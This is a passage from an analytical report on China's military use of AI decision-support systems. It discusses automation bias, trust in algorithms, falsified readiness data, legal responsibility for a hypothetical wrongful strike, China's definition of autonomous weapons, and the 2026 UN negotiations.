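The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. Pairs lost performance when they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A commander who picks one of three ranked plans is choosing from a fixed set, while one who drafts a plan with the program is creating something. The results therefore give some support to involving her earlier. PLA Daily usually promises that she will make the final choice, but choosing is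 the step where these experiments found losses.

This evidence doesn't show what would happen in a headquarters. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, the AI was older than today's language models, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither a human nor an AI can do alone, and running a large modern battle may be one of them.

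### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead to what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the brigade commander might shell a column because the program has labelled it hostile, although a scout has just reported that it is friendly. In an error of omission, she might ignore a road because the program has raised no alarm about it.

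The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or undue distrust, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By its account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

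Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program labels 200 vehicles and gets 30 wrong. An officer who has often seen it fail checks carefully and catches half of the errors, so 15 get through. Engineers then improve the program until it gets only ten wrong, and the officer relaxes and catches one. Only nine errors now get through, but she corrects one error instead of 15. If the enemy finds a decoy that pushes the program back to 30 errors, and she still catches only one in ten, 27 will get through.

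Most evidence on automation bias comes from civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered a few bonus points, and 236 completed the survey. Each cadet identified a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

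This design can distinguish trusting the algorithm too much (giving up a correct answer after bad advice) from trusting it too little (keeping a wrong answer despite good advice). The group advised by a human analyst helps to separate distrust of algorithms from ordinary stubbornness.

Before the survey, the researchers saw good arguments that officers could be either more or less prone to automation bias than the public. Officers might rely on software because they feel pressed for time and know their own limits, or their training might make them more careful. The survey found that cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and that their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

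Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also all attended an American academy, while the public respondents came from countries as different as Sweden, China and Japan. The cadets answered later, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

A more basic problem is that every participant formed an opinion before seeing the advice. In a headquarters, the software's label often comes first, so an officer may never form an independent opinion. The experiment probably understates automation bias there. It also compares cadets with civilians, so it does not show whether a cadet with an algorithm outperforms the algorithm alone.

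Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the early reports that Israeli operators reviewed each of Lavender's targets in seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of the program reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made the main human judgement when they set that level, and studying the operator at the screen would miss it.

### Trust and AI literacy in Chinese writing

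Some Chinese specialists fear that officers will not trust AI recommendations that nobody can explain, while others fear that relying on AI too heavily will lead to automation bias or accidental escalation. Both concerns appear in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study that reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16.

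An officer needs a record of a program's past performance to judge how far to trust it, and Chinese military writers doubted that the PLA had a good one. China has not fought a war for over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Success in exercises therefore gives a commander limited grounds for trusting a program in a war.

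Later writers place more of the burden on the officer. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Many called for AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use such systems well. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask the right questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. In June 2025 PLA Daily compared good equipment to a violin and said that the player's skill matters more.

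Comparing a commander to a violinist makes the commander's task sound too easy. A violinist hears a wrong note at once, but a commander may not learn for hours that a program misread a column, and may never learn which plans it discarded.

Some PLA writers come closer to that problem when they warn of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm's choices lead users to overlook other sources and explanations. At the river, a program that has learned to put reports about bridges first might bury a report of enemy boats upstream. This differs from automation bias, where the officer sees contrary evidence but gives it too little weight. In a cocoon the evidence never reaches her, so she could judge everything on her screen correctly and still be wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese scholars also worry about errors so unlike human ones that users fail to look for them.

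Psychologists in China have examined the same questions outside the military. In their 2025 review calling for a balance between too much trust and too little, Zhu Ao and colleagues give two causes of undue distrust. People cannot follow how complex models reach their answers, and they forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's because they think machines should not make any. Too much trust can wear down people's alertness and confidence in their own ability, leaving them unable to decide alone when it matters.

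How a team divides decision power can also change what it decides. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment with risky economic choices in which people either led the machine or shared power with it equally. Those who led chose more aggressively and kept taking risks after failures. The equal teams were less aggressive but sometimes too cautious. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people feel safer, and so take more risks, when they believe they are in control. If the same holds in war, a promise of final authority might make a commander bolder without improving her judgement. But losing money in an experiment is very different from losing a battalion, and the effect could easily disappear.

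They recommend shifting power between human and machine as conditions change. They say that in most of today's systems the human still leads and the division of power adapts poorly.

### Do PLA authors overlook escalation?

Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to some dangers that foreign specialists often discuss, including AI acting outside human control and the escalation of conflicts, which they call potential blind spots. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* He examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. He reports warnings that unmanned weapons could escape control, that biased data could cause malfunctions, and that operations could move faster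 than political leaders and turn a crisis into an unintended war.

| Review | Material | Period | Attention to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles that discuss obstacles to military AI | 2020–2022 | Most of the cited authors thought new technologies could harm strategic stability |
| Takagi | About 370 theory articles in PLA Daily | 2023 | Authors acknowledged the risk |
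| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles | January 2024 to July 2025 | Relatively little |

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Takagi counts articles on uses of AI, such as 40 on military decision-making, but doesn't count those that give warnings. Escalation could come up in a fair number of his 132 articles and still receive "relatively little" attention overall.

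The choice of sources probably explains much of the rest. RAND's 16 journals are mostly technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Applications*. An engineer writing there about resisting radar jamming has little reason to ask whether a war might spread, whereas such questions suit PLA Daily's theory pages. Bresnick also searched for AI paired with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which made articles on escalation easier to find.

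Wang and colleagues also searched news outlets, including PLA Daily, so the journals cannot be the whole explanation. When a journal did not offer the full text online, they had to rely on abstracts or summaries, so they could easily have missed a warning near the end of an article.

The three periods do not overlap, so opinion may also have changed, or editors may have become stricter. Nobody can tell from these reviews alone, because each later period is covered by different sources. Searching PLA Daily for the same warnings in every year since 2018 would help separate the two explanations.

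RAND's review contains an exception, in which Shi Haiming of NUDT and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons might set off an arms race and make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. They present the danger as coming from another state, which may be easier to publish than an article about the risks of China's own systems. Wang and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the silence about risks: PLA researchers may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian safety specialists.

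"Blind spot" seems too strong for the PLA as a whole. Its newspaper printed a warning about vanishing human supervision as early as May 2020, and Takagi found similar concerns three years later. Those who build the systems may still think about escalation much less than those who write theory, which would matter because the builders choose what the software does.

Nouwens also warns that if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, a lack of understanding of how its decisions are formed, and from what data, could make escalation more likely. An adversary might then mistake a program's error for a deliberate order.

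### When officers feed the machine false reports

Even a well-trained commander with an accurate program will make bad decisions if subordinates lie in their reports. Lim argues that the purges make this more likely. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, and decision-support systems will process these reports as facts. The leadership would then receive the same false picture as before, but it would seem more certain because it came from a computer.

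Lim's counts support only part of this argument. About 340 of the PLA Daily articles he searched connect AI with training data or data quality. The yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 in the first half of 2026. The Chinese term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. More than a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but Lim found none that connects the fear created by a purge with the quality of the data that military AI uses, although he tried several combinations of search terms.

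The rest of Lim's argument is inference, because he did not measure how often officers falsify reports, whether the purges have made them do it more, or how much false data has reached any AI system. His best supporting evidence is the disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025, which warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The Commission would be unlikely to ban practices it thought never happened. But the regulations do not show that the purges caused them, and the rise in articles about fabrication could simply reflect a campaign to enforce the new rules.

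The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose the brigade reports that 90 of its 100 trucks work, when only 60 do. A program that uses the reported figure plans a six-hour crossing, which takes 540 truck-hours. With 60 trucks the crossing takes nine hours, and the troops due on the far bank by noon don't all arrive until three o'clock.

Human judgement could add a great deal here. A commander who knows that one battalion always exaggerates can discount its figures, while a program trained on the same false records has no way to correct them. But she may have approved the inflated report herself, and would then have to choose between accepting a bad plan and admitting that she misled her superiors.

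Lim exempts systems that depend mainly on sensors, such as those for targeting, computer vision and tracking submarines. False readiness reports are not among their main inputs, so the exemption is reasonable, though probably a little too broad. Even if sensors record a scripted exercise accurately, a model trained on the recording will learn how an opposing force behaves when it has been ordered to lose. People also label much of the data these systems learn from.

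Sensors could also reduce the problem for decision support, because officers would have fewer figures to invent if sensors recorded the condition of their trucks. Wang and colleagues report that units of several PLA services already use AI to manage warehouses, which might make some false stock figures harder to keep up. But sensors can't measure whether a battalion's officers are competent or its soldiers are willing to fight.

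Lim offers two explanations for the newspaper's silence. Editors may be unable to print that the Chairman's purges encourage lying, or the PLA may not have noticed the connection. He says his argument does not depend on the second, but he then claims that an army cannot address a problem it cannot discuss in its own press. That goes too far, because officers could discuss it in classified reports. The Commission is also trying to stop fabrication, even if it does not mention one likely cause.

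### Whether the proposed remedies work

Some PLA authors expect technology to make today's difficulties irrelevant. Takagi describes an article that compares these difficulties to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the city's 300,000 horses. Better technology is unlikely to eliminate automation bias, because people tend to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

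Explaining the machine's output is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample treat poor explainability as a major obstacle to trust, and Zhu and colleagues recommend clearer algorithms. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the human-AI pairs performed. Zhu and colleagues also warn that too much explanation overloads people, and cite research in which greater transparency could make users worse at noticing serious errors. An explanation can still help engineers find a fault or investigators reconstruct a decision, even if it does not help the commander during the battle.

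The suggestion of giving machines human-like traits needs more care. People may trust a program more readily if it seems to understand their feelings, but that doesn't make it more accurate. If an officer already trusts the program too much, these traits would make the problem worse.

Training has better prospects, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The PLA measures in RAND's review are still proposals. They include a standard curriculum, a library of cases in which humans and machines worked together, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects that use AI. The West Point result is consistent with training being effective, but a proper test would randomly assign officers to take the course or not, then give both groups the same mix of good and bad advice.

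Other Chinese researchers want software to adapt its recommendations to the user, for instance to her field of interest or her current stage in the OODA loop. This could save her time, but it could also create the information cocoon that other PLA authors fear if the program stops showing her material it rates as unnecessary for her.

Dividing the work in advance, so that the machine handles only the parts it does better, fits what many Chinese authors recommend, but only three of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tried it. The combined result of those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

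Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests an easier method: planting errors in the program's advice during exercises. Officers who know that some of the advice is wrong have a reason to keep checking it, and instructors can count how many errors they catch. The count would also give the PLA some idea of which commanders add judgement and which only approve what the program recommends. But it would be useful only if units reported it honestly, and a commander who missed most of the errors would have a reason to misreport it.

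## Responsibility and China's definition of autonomous weapons

A commander may have to answer for a decision to which she added very little judgement. PLA Daily's New Year's Eve article argued that a machine cannot take responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign group's statement to UN negotiators, says their draft on autonomous weapons similarly recognises that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Under this principle, only people can answer for a bad decision by a human-machine pair, but it may be hard to establish which people.

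### One wrongful strike

Suppose half the brigade is across the river when a drone films twelve vehicles on the road to the north. They are buses taking villagers away from the fighting. The program wrongly connects them with a radio message from an enemy unit nearby, labels the column hostile and puts a rocket strike at the top of its list. A scout has reported buses, but the program gave his report a low priority, and that morning a staff officer had set the commander's screen to hide low-priority reports. The screen gives the commander forty seconds to respond. She approves the strike, and thirty civilians die.

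Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that China has joined, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The commander decided, so she had this duty however much of the analysis the program did. Whether she broke it depends partly on the reason for the forty seconds. If the column really was about to reach her troops, she may have had no time to check. If an engineer chose forty seconds to keep the process moving, she could have waited and sent the drone lower.

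Even if she broke this duty, she may not have committed a war crime. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which China has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who approves sixty recommendations in half an hour could be careless with many of them without being reckless.

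The staff officer is harder to hold responsible. Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, but he only adjusted a screen, hours before anyone had seen the buses. The developer is even harder to hold responsible, because the law of armed conflict mainly binds the warring parties and the people who fight for them, and an engineer who trained a program two years earlier did not intend this strike. A civilian engineer might face a domestic court for negligence or fraud, while one at NUDT would also be subject to military discipline.

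Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, if they knew or should have known and failed to act. If the commander made an honest mistake, the superior who authorised the system is not liable on this basis, because the commander committed no crime and a program cannot commit one. The better argument is that the superior himself made a bad choice, since Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. Suppose tests showed that 2% of the strikes the program recommends would hit civilian vehicles, and the superior expects commanders to approve 500 recommendations unchanged. He can foresee about ten wrongful strikes but not which ones. His decision to authorise the system may have mattered most for civilians, but criminal law is poorly suited to judging it because it usually deals with particular attacks.

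| Who | Likely position on these facts | What would make the case much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | May have broken the duty to verify, but probably no war crime | She saw the scout's report and ignored it |
| Staff officer | Discipline for a careless setting | He read the report and hid it from her |
| Developer | Little exposure under the law of armed conflict | He concealed tests in which the program mistook buses for army lorries |
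| Superior | May have chosen an unsuitable means of attack | He knew of earlier strikes on buses and left the system running |
| The state | Owes compensation if its forces broke the rules | It put the system into service without a legal review |

In principle, the state is the easiest to hold responsible, because Article 91 makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind. In practice, the victims' government would need a court with jurisdiction, or enough leverage after the war to obtain payment.

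States that have joined the Protocol must also review new weapons for legality under Article 36. Gerald Mako points out in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about these reviews. He also argues that accountability becomes harder to establish when a system has substantial but not full autonomy. In the example, it's easy to identify the person who gave the order, but much harder to find anyone whose own fault was serious enough for a criminal conviction.

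Fusion makes this worse. The program may have given the scout's report a low priority because the commander ignored his reports in past exercises. In that case she unknowingly helped cause the error, which is a poor basis for blame. Replaying the case with the program's factory settings could show how much her habits affected the result, but not whether she should have realised this.

### China's five characteristics

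All these people could face the same questions whether or not the system counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters because it determines which systems a treaty might ban before they kill anyone.

China has explained its definition of autonomous weapons in papers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Unlike signed articles in PLA Daily, these papers give the government's position. A paper from April 2018 contains the first list of five characteristics. Kania, writing in Lawfare that month, found the definition very narrow. A few days after the paper appeared, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing or producing them, as Wareham (2018) recorded in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

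China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists essentially the same five characteristics that China used in 2018 to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, but applies them only to "unacceptable" ones. It also adds a category of acceptable autonomous weapons for states to regulate. The table compares the 2022 list with the brigade's planning system.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | Does the brigade's system have it? |
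|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Sufficient lethal payload and means | The rockets do, the software does not |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task | No, because the commander approves the strike |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it starts, nobody has any way to end the operation | No, because she can withhold the order or switch the program off |
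| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it selects targets, though sometimes wrongly |
| Evolution | It learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations | Probably not, because it learns her preferences but gains no new function |

China proposed a ban on systems with "all of the five characteristics", so the ban would cover only weapons that have all five. The paper introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to". If China later added a sixth characteristic and still required all of them, the ban would become narrower.

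Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, because it would attack regardless of the target and its own side could not stop it. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, so the proposed ban would add little to existing law, and China would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not accept that the definition was narrow. They thought rapid progress, especially in the United States, could soon produce weapons with no human oversight. But a weapon with no oversight would meet the second criterion and could still fail the fourth, for instance if it attacked only tanks.

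The two categories also leave out some weapons. According to the 2022 paper, acceptable systems are "always under human control", people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of armed conflict. A drone that attacks only tanks, does not learn, and cannot be recalled after launch would lack two of the five characteristics, so the proposed ban would not cover it. It would not be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it.

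### A commander inside the system

If a weapon is autonomous only when humans are absent from the entire process, one second of human approval is enough to exclude it from the definition. Suppose the brigade's system spends thirty minutes finding the column, interpreting it and planning the strike, and the commander spends one second pressing a key. The system would not be autonomous under this criterion, which sets no minimum for how much she must understand or change.

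This conclusion depends on when the "task" begins. If it begins with the first drone report, it includes her approval. If it begins when she presses the key, everything that follows could happen without a human, and the system might meet the criterion. But the second reading would be far too broad, because it would also cover ordinary unguided rockets, since nobody intervenes in their flight.

The proposed ban would not cover the system even if the commander were removed. The system could then meet the criterion for autonomy, but engineers could still switch it off, it would still choose between targets, and it would gain no unexpected abilities. Her presence matters more under the 2018 list, because a system that failed those criteria did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon at all.

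The 2022 paper restricts its subject to "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". A planning program has no payload, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly reply that the papers are meant to address weapons, not command software. But the 2022 paper also discusses how forces reach decisions, dividing the "killing chain" of a weapons system into the steps of the OODA loop. It argues that autonomy at some of these steps need not cause indiscriminate effects. China therefore considered machines that make part of the decision, and it argued against general restrictions on them.

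The paper is also inconsistent about where the killing chain begins. It counts observation as part of the chain, but elsewhere gives drones that collect intelligence as an example of autonomy outside it. The brigade's strike went wrong during observation and orientation, when the program misread a drone's film and gave a scout's report a low priority.

The UN experts' draft might cover more of the software. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Headquarters software could be one of those components if it controls the rockets directly. But the combination must also identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so a system that needs a commander's approval would probably still fall outside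 the definition.

Another reply is that China also wants human control over the systems it would permit. Its 2022 paper calls for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle and comprehensive training for the people who develop and use it. A military that followed these requirements might have caught the confusion over buses in testing. But China would let each country choose its own measures. Mako thinks the Chinese position is closer to a human on the loop than to human approval of every target. An integrated decision system could easily satisfy it, because the commander can suspend the system at any time, even if she never has a good reason to.

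### Nuclear weapons and advice from AI

China made its most specific commitment on human control in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary repeated the point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that China had never made this statement before.

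The statement does not specify what AI may do before the decision. A program could report an incoming attack with an estimate of certainty, then give a leader three responses and six minutes to choose one. The leader would still make the decision, as the two governments promised.

Such advice can easily mislead. Suppose a warning program detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Suppose also that a real attack comes about once in a million days. Over a million days, the program would give about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so any alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. A leader who hears only that the program detects 99% of attacks might believe that an alarm is almost certainly real. Human control over the decision would not prevent this error unless someone had explained the numbers beforehand.

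A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution goes further by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This could cover warning software as well as the final order. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. China did not vote against the resolution, unlike the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

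Xi and Donald Trump discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two sides described the result differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the Xinhua passage Rediff quotes, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Even Bessent's version would require little of the human, since the commander who approved the strike on the buses was involved in that decision.

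### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, completing its three-year mandate, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the report sets out "elements for an instrument" that could form the basis of negotiations. However, states did not all agree on the force of the report's wording. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in the closing session that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant human control.

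The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating binding rules immediately. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

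China's position is less clear. It abstained on 29 October, when 163 states supported a UN resolution urging negotiations and five opposed it, and it had abstained a year earlier on a resolution that 156 states supported. But RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian's account of the conference, lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Abstaining and supporting a protocol can be consistent, because China has said for years that it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls this a calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

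China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a CCW meeting a year before the conference, calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and stresses consensus. Because any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision, China could support a ban in principle for a long time without having to accept one. It also did not need to block anything in November, since Russia was already doing so.

A rule on checking targets would affect integrated decision systems more than China's five criteria would. RBC-Ukraine reports that an earlier UN draft required a human to check military targets identified by AI before a strike, and that American and Russian delegates removed the requirement. That requirement would have applied to the buses even though the commander approved the strike. The drafters would still have had to define a check, because a commander who looked at the program's label for forty seconds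 could claim to have made one.
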